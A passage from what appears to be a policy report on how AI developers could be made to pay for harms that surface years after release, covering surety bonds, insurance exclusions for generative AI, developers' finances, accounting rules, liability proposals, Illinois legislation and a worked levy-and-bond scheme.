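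However, a small firm's costs may be low partly because other people bear some of its risk. The Texas results suggest that making such firms cover that risk can move production to safer companies. A regulator could reduce the burden on newcomers by letting them build up a trust over several years, with a surety bond covering the rest until the trust is full. If small firms were exempt altogether, the requirement would not cover the companies most likely to be unable to pay.

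Regulators have set bonds too low more often than too high. A larger bond costs the company money immediately, while any shortfall appears years later, often under another government. The $10,000 lease bond stayed the same for more than 60 years. Adjusting bonds automatically for inflation and requiring regular independent estimates would make it harder to leave a bond unchanged for so long.

### Why people are harder to cover than land

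Bonds work best when the company's duty is a specific job, such as plugging a well. An engineer can estimate the cost, an inspector can check whether the work is done, and the regulator can then release the money. If the company fails, the regulator can collect the money itself, so nobody has to identify individual victims.

Injuries to people have none of these advantages. Nobody knows at the start how many there will be, and each victim may have to prove the cause. In the earlier example of a product with 2 million users, a $180 million bond could be ten times too large or ten times too small. A regulator would also struggle to know when it could safely release the bond, because ten years without claims might mean that the product is harmless or that the illness takes 15 years to appear.

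US hazardous waste rules require a landfill owner to base its financial assurance for closure on a cost estimate for that site. For injuries and property damage from gradual pollution, the rules instead require $3 million of cover per incident and $6 million a year, regardless of how many people live nearby. The regulator chose fixed sums because it had no comparable way to estimate the harm to people.

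In the 1990s, the economists Larson and Knudson studied bonds for unknown hazards too, comparing them with legal liability and two kinds of safety standard for field tests of genetically modified organisms. All four worked worst when the research firm was small relative to its potential gains. A bond large enough to cover the worst outcome would stop such a firm from doing the research, while a smaller bond would leave the public at risk of losses it didn't cover.

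A bond can still pay for specific tasks that help people who fall ill later, such as storing records or running medical checks. The regulator can price those tasks in advance and see whether the company has carried them out. Compensation for injuries needs a source of money that can grow if more people make claims than expected.

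## What AI developers could pay with in 2026

AI developers generally do not have to post a bond or fund a trust before releasing a product. Someone who discovers a harm years later therefore depends on the developer's insurance and whatever the company still owns.

### Exclusions for generative AI

Most US businesses have a commercial general liability policy, which covers injuries they cause to other people. Most insurers base these policies on standard forms drafted by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO introduced optional wording that excludes generative AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that form CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage and a third category that includes defamation when they arise "out of" generative AI, meaning a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including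 text, images and code. A narrower form, CG 40 48, excludes only the third category, and CG 35 08 is the exclusion for policies that cover only a company's products.

Many US courts read "arising out of" as requiring only some causal connection. Suppose a programmer accepts a suggestion from an AI coding tool, a colleague reviews it carelessly, and a thief exploits the resulting flaw six years later. The insurer could argue that the loss arose out of generative AI even though the careless review contributed to it. It is less clear whether the definition covers other tools. Lawyers could argue over whether the marks that colonoscopy software puts on a screen count as either content or a response.

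The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for professional liability and some other policies. It removes coverage for claims over anyone's actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG and Great American had also asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. Regulatory filings show what insurers may exclude, but not how many contracts contain the exclusions.

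A companion app developer that bought standard occurrence cover in 2024 and 2025 may still be insured for injuries that happened in those years, even if its 2026 policy excludes generative AI.

### Policies that do not mention AI

Insurers use the term "silent AI" for the risk they carry under policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists six types of existing insurance with this risk, including cyber insurance and technology errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in software and technical services. Silence often helps the policyholder, because courts tend to read unclear terms against the insurer that wrote them.

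But the policy's other terms still apply, and they can leave a gap. Technology policies usually exclude bodily injury, while general liability policies for technology companies often exclude professional services. Suppose a company sells an AI scribe that omits an allergy, and a patient has a severe reaction. The technology insurer may refuse to pay because the loss is a bodily injury. The general liability insurer may also refuse, on the grounds that a professional service caused the injury or, under the new wording, that generative AI did. The company could hold both policies and still have no cover. The hospital's malpractice insurance would probably pay, if the hospital still has a policy that applies when the patient claims.

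After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, Lloyd's of London told its insurers to state clearly whether certain property policies covered cyber losses. If insurers do the same for AI, new policies will become clearer, but courts may have to spend decades interpreting older policies that don't mention AI.

### Insurance written for AI

Leung and colleagues found 14 publicly offered insurance policies and add-ons that cover some AI losses. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has sold one that pays when an AI model performs worse than its seller promised. Armilla, a specialist backed by insurers at Lloyd's, launched AI liability cover in April 2025. AIUC, a start-up that insures AI agents, followed that July. Other products cover copyright disputes, self-driving vehicles or fraud using faked video.

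The limits on AI insurance are small. Armilla has advertised cover of up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC up to $50 million. If each injured person lost $90,000, as in the earlier examples, $50 million would compensate about 550 people.

Leung and colleagues counted a product as covering a risk if its marketing named that risk, so the contracts may cover less. Marketing pages also rarely specify whether a policy is claims-made, but it probably is, as with technology and cyber insurance. Munich Re's performance cover depends on how the model performs during the contract, so it is even less useful for an illness that appears ten years later.

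The table gives the likely position for each of the four late harms, assuming that the victim claims while the right policy still applies.

| Late harm | Ordinary policy that does not mention AI | Policy with a broad AI exclusion | AI-specific policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression after years of chatbot use | Possibly, if the court treats it as bodily injury | No | Doubtful, because most cover errors and malfunctions |
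| Cancer missed by a doctor who lost skill | Probably, under malpractice insurance | Disputed | Unlikely if the doctor was working without AI |
| Allergic reaction caused by a false record | Probably for the hospital, less clearly for the software maker | Probably not | Possibly, if it includes bodily injury |
| Files destroyed through a flaw in AI-written code | Often, under cyber or technology insurance | Probably not | Possibly, if it covers coding errors |

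None of these policies would normally compensate the doctor for the lost skill itself.

Larger limits are hard to obtain because one mistake by a model's developer could harm thousands of insured businesses at once. Leung and colleagues cite Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who told the Financial Times that insurers might absorb a very large loss at one company but could not easily price this "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

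### Anthropic's cash and commitments

The most detailed public account of a large AI developer's finances is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Anthropic told investors that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It doubted that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", had the capacity to cover a catastrophe (quoted in Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It also warned that insurers might lack the necessary expertise (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

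Companies have a reason to list every risk they can think of in these filings, because a warning helps their defense if shareholders later sue. The passage also concerns a single enormous incident. Insurers might have enough capacity to pay a long series of modest claims but owe nothing on them because the policies had expired.

Anthropic's own resources are much larger than any AI insurance policy on sale. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion on hand, and had positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. The Associated Press reported that its November share sale came to about $81 billion, although the filing allowed existing shareholders to sell some of the shares and keep that money.

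Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and each injury costs $90,000. If it injures one user in 1,000, the injuries would cost $9 billion in total, or about 7% of Anthropic's $131 billion in cash. If it injures one in 100, they would cost $90 billion, or about 69%. Anthropic could pay either amount today if it didn't need the cash for anything else.

But Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, disclosed about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) says the spending will take place over the next two decades, which averages about $45 billion a year. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, equivalent to $68 billion a year, so Anthropic can probably meet these commitments if it keeps growing, but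 it would struggle if revenue fell by half.

If the company failed, the commitments would also reduce what injured users received. Suppliers could claim damages for the broken contracts, and US bankruptcy law generally gives injured people no priority over suppliers. Suppose a failed developer has $20 billion left after paying its secured lenders. It owes injured users $20 billion and its suppliers $180 billion. Everyone receives 10% of what they are owed, so the users share $2 billion instead of the full $20 billion they would have received without the suppliers' claims.

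Indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's legal costs or damages, could create further claims against AI developers. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company's filing disclosed some indemnities with no upper limit. The indemnities that AI companies advertise to business customers mostly concern copyright and other intellectual property, so a hospital that owes money to an injured patient probably could not use one. But a business facing a copyright suit could use one, and if the AI developer went bankrupt, that business's claim would compete with those of injured users.

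Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. This duty might make the directors more willing to compensate users, but it does not give users a right to compensation. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce it.

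### OpenAI, Google and smaller developers

OpenAI depends more heavily on new investment. Its 2025 accounts, made public through the press, showed revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, or about $2.60 spent for every dollar earned, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Nearly half of the spending went to Microsoft. Investors may be happy to finance data centres that could bring in revenue, but they have less reason to finance compensation for a product people no longer use.

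In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, though one source said the figure was much lower. OpenAI had also discussed creating a captive, an insurance company it would own. A captive can set premiums aside and buy reinsurance, but if OpenAI provided all its capital, it would add little outside money. The captive would protect people who claim years later only if rules stopped OpenAI from taking the money back.

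Google is in the strongest position to pay because it does not depend on AI sales. Its parent, Alphabet, made more than $130 billion in profit in 2025, mostly from advertising. It could pay for harm from a failed chatbot with money from its other businesses, as Johnson & Johnson could have done for talc. A claimant would still have to show that Google, rather than the maker of an app built on its model, was legally responsible.

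Character Technologies is at the other extreme. The winning bids for its assets came to about $2.50 per US account, before subtracting its debts. Small companies like it build many of the products that people use directly.

For developers of open-weight models, more use does not necessarily bring in more revenue. A million people can download a model without paying anything, and each copy could cause harm. Common open-source licences disclaim liability, but the disclaimer does not bind a stranger whom the software injures. Collecting damages may be harder than establishing liability. Alibaba and Meta, which have both published weights, have other large businesses, while a small laboratory may have only its staff and rented computers. If the developer is in China and has no assets in the United States, an American claimant who wins in a US court could still have to ask a Chinese court to enforce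 the judgment. A volunteer who removes a model's safeguards and republishes it will rarely have enough money to justify a lawsuit.

### The $1.5 billion copyright settlement

In September 2025 a judge gave preliminary approval to a settlement in which Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The deal covered about 482,000 works, at roughly $3,000 each, and let Anthropic pay in instalments for up to two years. Sellers notes that Anthropic's insurance did not cover the full amount. The company had just raised $13 billion from investors, so it could afford the rest.

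The settlement shows that a young AI company can pay a very large sum when it is growing quickly, and that lawyers can organise payments to hundreds of thousands of people. Being able to organise payments on that scale would be useful for any AI harm that affects many users.

It is a poor test of late harm, though, because the main facts were already known. The downloads had taken place in 2021 and 2022, and the lawyers could compile a list of the books. No author had to show that the downloads had caused an illness, and no new books would join the list ten years later. Copyright law also sets damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, with the highest amounts for wilful infringement. Both sides could therefore calculate that the possible total for 482,000 works ran from about $360 million to $72 billion.

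The timing also helped the authors. They sued in 2024, when investors were competing to fund Anthropic, and settled a year later. A chatbot user who falls ill in 2041 would have to collect from whatever the company had become by then.

### Losses that do not appear in the accounts

Accounting rules do not make a developer set money aside for such a user. Under US rules, a company must record a loss from a legal claim when the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. "Probable" means likely, which accountants usually treat as well above 50%. If a loss is only reasonably possible, the company describes it in the notes to its accounts and gives an estimated range, or states that it cannot estimate one. If nobody has made a claim and the company has no sign that anyone is considering one, it need not mention the loss unless a claim is probable and could reasonably succeed.

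Suppose a developer's researchers find weak signs in 2027 that its chatbot may cause depression. Nobody has sued, so the accounts will probably contain nothing about it. In 2032 several studies support the link and 50 users sue. The developer describes the lawsuits in a note to its accounts, but its profits are unchanged. In 2035 it loses the first trials and expects to pay between $2 billion and $10 billion in total. If no figure in that range is a better estimate than the others, US rules require it to record the minimum, $2 billion. International rules, which most listed European companies use, would require the midpoint, $6 billion, if every figure were equally likely.

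US accounting rules prohibit reserves for general business risks because companies once used vague reserves to hide profits in good years and bring them back in bad ones, which misled investors. Insurers, by contrast, must estimate claims that people have not yet reported, because paying claims is their business.

Recording a reserve reduces the profit a company reports but doesn't set any cash aside, so the company can still spend the money on computers. US tax law gives it another reason to delay doing so, because it can generally deduct compensation for injuries only when it pays. It can deduct money it puts into a qualifying settlement fund, but only after an event has led to at least one claim.

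### The same developer in 15 years

A company's wealth today is weak evidence of what it will own in 2041. Nortel, a Canadian maker of telecommunications equipment, accounted for more than a third of the value of Toronto's main share index in 2000. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2009. Nortel had been paying long-term disability benefits to hundreds of former employees, largely out of its current income instead of money set aside in advance. Those benefits stopped at the end of 2010, and the employees recovered only part of what they lost.

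Other technology companies became far richer over the same period, and today's leading AI developers may too. Nobody can measure their long-term risk of failure from such a short history. If it were 5% a year, a developer would have a 54% chance of failing within 15 years. Late claims would also tend to arrive when a developer was less able to pay them, because evidence that its product causes illness could drive away customers and lower its share price.

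Even without going bankrupt, a developer could leave less for later claimants by paying dividends, buying back shares or pledging its assets to lenders. US courts can reverse some payments to shareholders, but generally only if the company was already in financial trouble or meant to cheat its creditors, and usually only for about four years afterwards. If a healthy developer paid its shareholders $50 billion in 2030, a person who fell ill in 2041 almost certainly could not recover any of it.

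## Proposals for making AI developers financially responsible

Scholars, insurers and legislators have proposed several ways to make AI developers pay for harm. Most of these proposals are meant for sudden catastrophes. Some would also help victims of harm that appears years after release, or could with small changes, but at least one could leave those victims worse off.

### Strict liability backed by insurance

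The law professor Gabriel Weil wants the law to treat training and releasing the most advanced AI models as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make developers strictly liable. His paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also proposes compulsory liability insurance and a new use of punitive damages, which are payments above the victim's own loss. No company could pay for the worst catastrophes afterwards, so courts would make the developer pay earlier, when its model caused a smaller harm that could have become a catastrophe. As a simplified example, if an incident caused $10 million of damage but had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $500 billion, a court could add as much as $500 million in punitive damages.

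Strict liability would help the hypothetical Character.AI user because she would not have to show what a careful company would have done in 2023. She would still have to prove causation, sue in time and find someone able to pay. The punitive damages would help her less, since a slow illness rarely produces a visible near miss. Compulsory insurance would help only if the policy still applied when she made her claim, and a lapsed claims-made policy would not.

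In October 2020, the European Parliament asked for a law that would make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and require them to carry insurance. Injured people would have had 30 years from the date of the harm to file a claim. The law would have capped payments for death or injury at €2 million. The European Commission instead proposed a weaker directive without an insurance duty, and later withdrew the proposal.

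Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes a narrower duty to insure. It would apply only to the few companies building the most advanced models and only to specified catastrophes, but each company would need at least about $2 billion of cover. After talking to insurers, Trout expects cover of a few hundred million dollars to cost 6% to 10% of the policy limit, or $18 million to $30 million for a $300 million policy. Insurers would probably refuse to sell cover well above $500 million.

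Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they failed to agree, the government could force insurance companies to provide the cover jointly. Developers could not use a subsidiary that insured only its parent (a single-parent captive), because this would do little to correct their overconfidence.

The proposal leaves out routine product harms, partly because customers already punish companies for them. Trout also cites studies in which insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes led to more of it, while insurance against rare disasters, such as storage tank leaks, made companies more careful. But customers can't punish a company for an illness nobody has noticed yet, so the argument for leaving out routine harms is weaker when they appear late.

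Trout prefers strict liability, ideally with one company solely liable, as in the nuclear industry. Exclusive liability could make late victims worse off. If only the model's developer were liable and it closed, a patient injured by an AI scribe built on the model could not sue the scribe's maker instead. The EU product liability directive protects such a patient better by letting them collect the full sum from any liable company. Exclusive liability would be safe for late victims only if the developer's insurance still paid claims after the developer closed.

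Trout works for AIUC, the start-up that insures AI agents, and so has a commercial interest in the subject, although AIUC did not fund the paper.

### Making the rest of the industry pay

*Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman) proposes that the leading AI companies cover one another's largest debts. If one company caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of it, the others would pay the rest in proportion to how risky they were. A formula could estimate each company's risk from figures such as its computing power and AI revenue.

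Suppose company A causes $50 billion of damage and can pay only $20 billion. The other companies would cover the remaining $30 billion in proportion to the risk each poses. If B, C and D account for 50%, 30% and 20% of that risk, they would pay $15 billion, $9 billion and $6 billion. Friedman expects the threat of these payments to make rivals monitor one another and share safety tools. It would also weaken the incentive to cut corners in a race, since each company would have a financial stake in the others' safety.

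The proposal covers only catastrophes, but legislators could lower the threshold. Friedman modelled it on the state associations that pay claims against failed insurers, which already handle ordinary claims. A harder problem is deciding which rivals should pay. If a developer releases a chatbot in 2027, closes in 2033 and faces claims in 2041, some of the leading companies in 2041 may have been founded after it closed, too late to have monitored it. Charging the companies that were its rivals in 2027 would be fairer, but some of them may have closed too. Small app makers such as Character Technologies would also probably fall outside a group limited to leading developers.

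Olivia Erdélyi and Gábor Erdélyi, who study AI regulation, proposed AI guarantee schemes based on ideas from financial regulation. The industry would at least partly fund the schemes, which would pay claims that are very hard or impossible to win in court, especially where nobody could have foreseen the harm. This suits late harm particularly well because a victim would not need to show that the developer should have predicted an illness ten years ahead. The schemes would still need rules for deciding whether AI caused the illness, and enough money for an unknown number of claims.

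A no-fault fund for AI injuries could work in a similar way. Tran considers vaccine compensation and pooled nuclear funds as possible models for compensating AI harm that crosses borders, but does not propose a specific scheme. Trout argues that national funds financed by a fixed tax, such as the US fund for oil spills, do the least to make companies careful and make sense only alongside strict regulation. A fund could vary each developer's charge according to its record, but it would have little record to use at first because the harms appear late.

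### Catastrophe bonds and state backing

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) says insurers could sell AI cover with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if they cooperated. For the most extreme losses, it suggests a mutual insurer for developers, special liability rules, catastrophe bonds and government support.

With a catastrophe bond, unlike the surety bonds that mining companies buy, investors put up money, say $500 million, and receive interest. If a specified disaster happens before the bond matures, typically in about three years, some or all of their money goes towards the losses. Otherwise they get it back. A three-year bond would not cover depression that a chatbot causes after ten years, and investors would be reluctant to leave their money at risk for 25 years.

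Governments could cover losses that are too large for insurers, as the US government does for terrorism. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. Injury claims that build up slowly would be much less likely to cause such a panic, so this argument for public money does not apply to late harm. A government could still pay people harmed by a developer that had since closed, then recover the cost from the industry. The US terrorism programme can recover some of its spending through surcharges on later insurance policies.

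Trout and colleagues also recommend a shared database of AI incidents, which could help late victims more than a catastrophe bond would. If insurers pooled their claims, they might notice a pattern that no single doctor or hospital could see. The report's advice on exclusions is less helpful to victims. It recommends that insurers exclude losses they cannot yet insure, such as those from a failure at the company supplying the underlying model. Three such companies account for more than 80% of deployments, so the exclusion could apply to a flaw shared by thousands of programs.

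### Objections to heavier liability

Liability can discourage a product that does more good than harm, because the maker pays for the harm but doesn't receive all of the benefit. The AI tool for colonoscopy may be an example. If the Polish result is right and a hospital uses AI in 700 of 1,000 examinations, doctors would find about 56 more adenomas in those 700 and 18 fewer in the other 300. A developer that had to pay for all 18 missed adenomas might withdraw the tool.

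The developer could raise its price to reflect the 38 extra adenomas, and hospitals might be willing to pay. But this works only if the developer can predict its liability fairly well. Uncertainty about who will pay for harms can also slow adoption. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they feared errors. Clear liability rules might therefore help some useful products, even if they make others more expensive.

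Some critics would rely more on contracts to assign responsibility. A hospital and a software company know more about a particular AI scribe than legislators do. The hospital may be able to check the scribe's notes more cheaply than the developer can prevent every error, and the contract price can reflect that. In 2025, the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a related approach that would protect developers that pass private safety certification from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

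Contracts work best between businesses that can judge the risk and will both still exist when the harm appears. A patient has no contract with the AI scribe's developer, and a 14-year-old can't bargain over an app's terms. Certification would reflect what experts knew at release, when they know least about harms that appear later.

Insurers may not make developers much safer either. Critics cited by Trout have found insurers underpricing risks to win customers, encouraging box-ticking and helping companies hide information to avoid liability. The professors Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers can distinguish a careful AI company from a careless one, given insurers' record with cyberattacks. Trout accepts that this would be difficult but replies that insurers could still require specific precautions. They could also charge more to companies with larger operations, which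 would at least discourage excessive use of a risky product.

Late harm strengthens the critics' case because an insurer might collect premiums for ten years before learning that it had charged too little. But Trout's case studies suggest that insurers do much better with risks they have thought of. They have priced nuclear accidents fairly well, while the September 11 attacks and long pandemic lockdowns caught them by surprise. Requiring insurers to consider specified late harms, even with poor data, could prevent another surprise like asbestos.

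Some developers would escape most of these proposals. The maker of a free open-weight model may have no revenue on which to charge a levy and no customers whose payments could cover its insurance premiums. Foreign developers are also hard to hold responsible. Tran gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. A local court can deal with the chatbot company fairly easily, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. Tran also argues that competition over AI makes it hard for countries to agree on an international compensation scheme.

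A country could instead put the duty on whoever sells AI products there. The duty would cover importers of foreign products and companies that charge for access to a free model, but not a person who downloads a model and runs it at home. The companies easiest to reach would also bear more of the cost, which could give free models an advantage unrelated to safety.

### The Illinois dispute and the companies' positions

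Illinois considered both a liability shield and tougher safety rules in 2026. The shield bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), was filed in February. It would have protected a developer from liability for "critical harms" it had not caused intentionally or recklessly, as long as it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations or more than $100 million of computing.

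*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported in April that the critical harms included the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of more than $1 billion. At the time, OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get so much protection in return for so little. Anat Lior, an expert on AI liability, told Munis that the law on highly dangerous activities does not usually require proof of intent or recklessness.

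In May, OpenAI's representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444" (quoted in Miller 2026, *It's just a bill*). She said OpenAI had supported other parts of the bill and that people had misread its silence about the safe harbor. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, described the company's blanket support as an oversight, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*. On 22 May the Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee.

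OpenAI and Anthropic supported a different bill, SB 315, which the governor signed in July. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire independent auditors to check each year whether they comply, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start a year later. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose partners include Google and Amazon, objected that the bill was "all liability and no standards" and that the auditors would be untested.

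SB 315 will do little to compensate late victims. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that only the state's attorney general can enforce it and that it gives individuals no new right to sue. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns $3 million in revenue in about 23 minutes. An earlier version of the bill, SB 3261, went further by making developers liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death, according to Munis's description in April.

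Another Illinois proposal, the General Assembly's *SB3502* (2026), is closer to ordinary product liability. It would let people sue AI developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. A deployer that substantially changed a product would be liable as a developer. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a federal bill proposed in June 2025, would give developers more protection. A developer that published certain technical information would generally be immune from lawsuits over errors made when professionals such as doctors used its AI. A patient injured by a false allergy record might then be able to sue only the hospital or doctor.

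Anthropic set out its most detailed position in a policy framework published in June (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic opposes giving companies immunity just because they comply with federal safety rules, and it wants claims under state law to survive. This would preserve the claims that most late victims rely on. But the duties the framework proposes for developers are mainly testing, disclosure, independent evaluation and security. They do not include buying insurance or paying into a fund, and they focus on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems and automated research.

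OpenAI's rejection of the Illinois liability shield leaves ordinary lawsuits in place but does not commit the company to set money aside. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a framework for federal rules, calls liability for severe harms the hardest part to pin down. Agreeing on who must have money available, and for how long, is even harder when harm appears years after release.

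### Which instrument suits which harm

None of the four older instruments suits every AI harm that appears years after release. The table shows whether, under each one, someone could estimate the cost, recognise a valid claim and still find the money when it was needed.

| Late harm | Bankruptcy trust | Compensation fund | Long-tail insurance | Bond or other money set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
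| Emotional dependence | Poor: a diagnosis of depression does not identify its cause | Fair for treatment, poor for large awards, because many people would qualify whom the chatbot did not harm | Poor for now: estimates of the number of claims could be wrong a hundredfold | Good for storing records, poor for injuries of unknown cost |
| Lost skills | Poor: the doctor usually has no legal claim for the trust to pay | Good for retraining, which needs no proof of injury | Fair for injured patients through the hospital's insurance, poor for the doctor | Fair: a regulator can price a retraining course, but not the lost skill |
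| False records | Poor for corrections, which should start before a bankruptcy; fair for injuries | Good: correcting records early costs less than treating injuries | Good for injuries if the policy lasts long enough, because each has a date and a victim | Good for keeping logs and warning hospitals after the developer closes |
| Security flaws | Poor: thieves may use a flaw before the trust opens | Good: searching for flaws and repairing them is a specific job | Fair: insurers can value each loss, but one flaw may affect thousands of customers | Good for continuing security updates after the developer closes |

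A fund suits early repairs, and a bond suits the tasks a developer leaves behind when it closes. It is harder to decide whether courts or a fund should handle injury claims. Courts are slow and expensive, but a fund with simple criteria could spend most of its money on people whose illness had another cause.

### A scheme with a levy, a bond and lawsuits

One possible scheme would fund repairs with a levy, cover a developer's exit with a bond, and leave injury claims to the courts. In this example, which uses only invented numbers, developers A, B and C sell coding tools and AI scribes from 2027 to 2036. Each year A earns $10 billion from them, B $6 billion and C $4 billion.

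The developers pay 0.5% of this revenue into a repair fund, which receives $100 million a year, or $1 billion in total. Hospitals and software owners can use the fund to find and correct false records and flawed code. Each developer also buys a surety bond before it starts selling. C's bond is for $40 million, enough to store its logs, warn its customers and provide security updates for ten years after C closes. Injured people sue the developers in the usual way.

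The planners expect each year's sales to require $100 million of repairs and cause $60 million of injuries, both five years later. Ignoring interest and inflation, the fund grows to $500 million by the end of 2031. It then takes in and pays out $100 million a year through 2036, and runs out in 2041. The developers and their insurers pay the $600 million that courts award for injuries from 2032 to 2041.

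### What happens when the plan goes wrong

Suppose repairs and injuries cost twice as much as expected. The fund pays out $200 million a year from 2032 and is empty by the end of 2036, with another $1 billion of repairs still to come. If the regulator notices at the start of 2034, it can cover the whole gap by raising the levy to about 2.2% for the last three years of sales. Developers and their customers then bear the cost. If the regulator does nothing, hospitals and software owners have to pay for the remaining repairs or leave the errors in place. The developers and their insurers owe another $600 million for injuries, which they can pay as long as they are solvent.

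Now suppose costs are as expected but arrive ten years later. The fund still has $1 billion but has to hold it for longer. If its investments lag behind repair costs by 1% a year, it loses about $96 million of buying power, and hospitals and software owners have to make up the difference. Injured people could lose much more, because their injuries now happen 15 years after the product's sale. A ten-year repose period would bar all $600 million in claims, even though all three developers could pay.

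If C closes at the end of 2031 instead, the repair fund has no shortfall, because C has paid $100 million and its products will need $100 million of repairs. The bond pays for C's remaining tasks. But C's products will cause $60 million of injuries between 2032 and 2036, and C has no money left. Even occurrence policies from 2027 to 2031 would not normally cover these later injuries. The victims bear the loss unless they can sue someone else, such as the hospital.

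The three problems are worse together. Without C's sales after 2031, the fund collects $900 million, and that money loses about $86 million of buying power during the extra ten years. Repairs cost $1.8 billion, so the fund is about $986 million short. Nobody discovers the shortfall until 2042, six years after the last sale, when these products have no revenue left to charge. C's bond also stops paying for C's logs just before C's first victims need them.

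| What changes | Shortfall for repairs | Who bears it | Unpaid injury claims, borne by victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | Nobody | $0 |
| Costs double | $1 billion | Developers and their customers if the levy rises in time; otherwise hospitals and software owners | $0 |
| Harm appears ten years later | $96 million | Hospitals and software owners | $600 million with a ten-year cut-off, otherwise $0 |
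| C closes after 2031 | $0 | Nobody | $60 million |
| All three | $986 million | Hospitals and software owners | $1.08 billion with a ten-year cut-off, otherwise $120 million |

Each weakness needs a different remedy. Legislators could let the fund charge later AI products if repairs cost more than expected, though companies that had no part in the original harm would pay some of the cost. Legislators could also extend the deadline for injuries from old defects as well as for slow illnesses. Insurance tied to the year of sale, like French construction cover, could pay C's victims after C closed. The bond could cover 25 years of log storage instead of ten, which would probably cost much less than 25 years of security updates.

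The levy would still raise no money from free models. If a fourth developer gave away a coding model whose code needed another $20 million of repairs a year, the fund would fall $200 million short over ten years of use. The fund could charge companies that host the model or sell products built on it, but programmers who ran the model on their own computers would pay nothing. The fund would have to exclude their code or make paying customers cover its repair.
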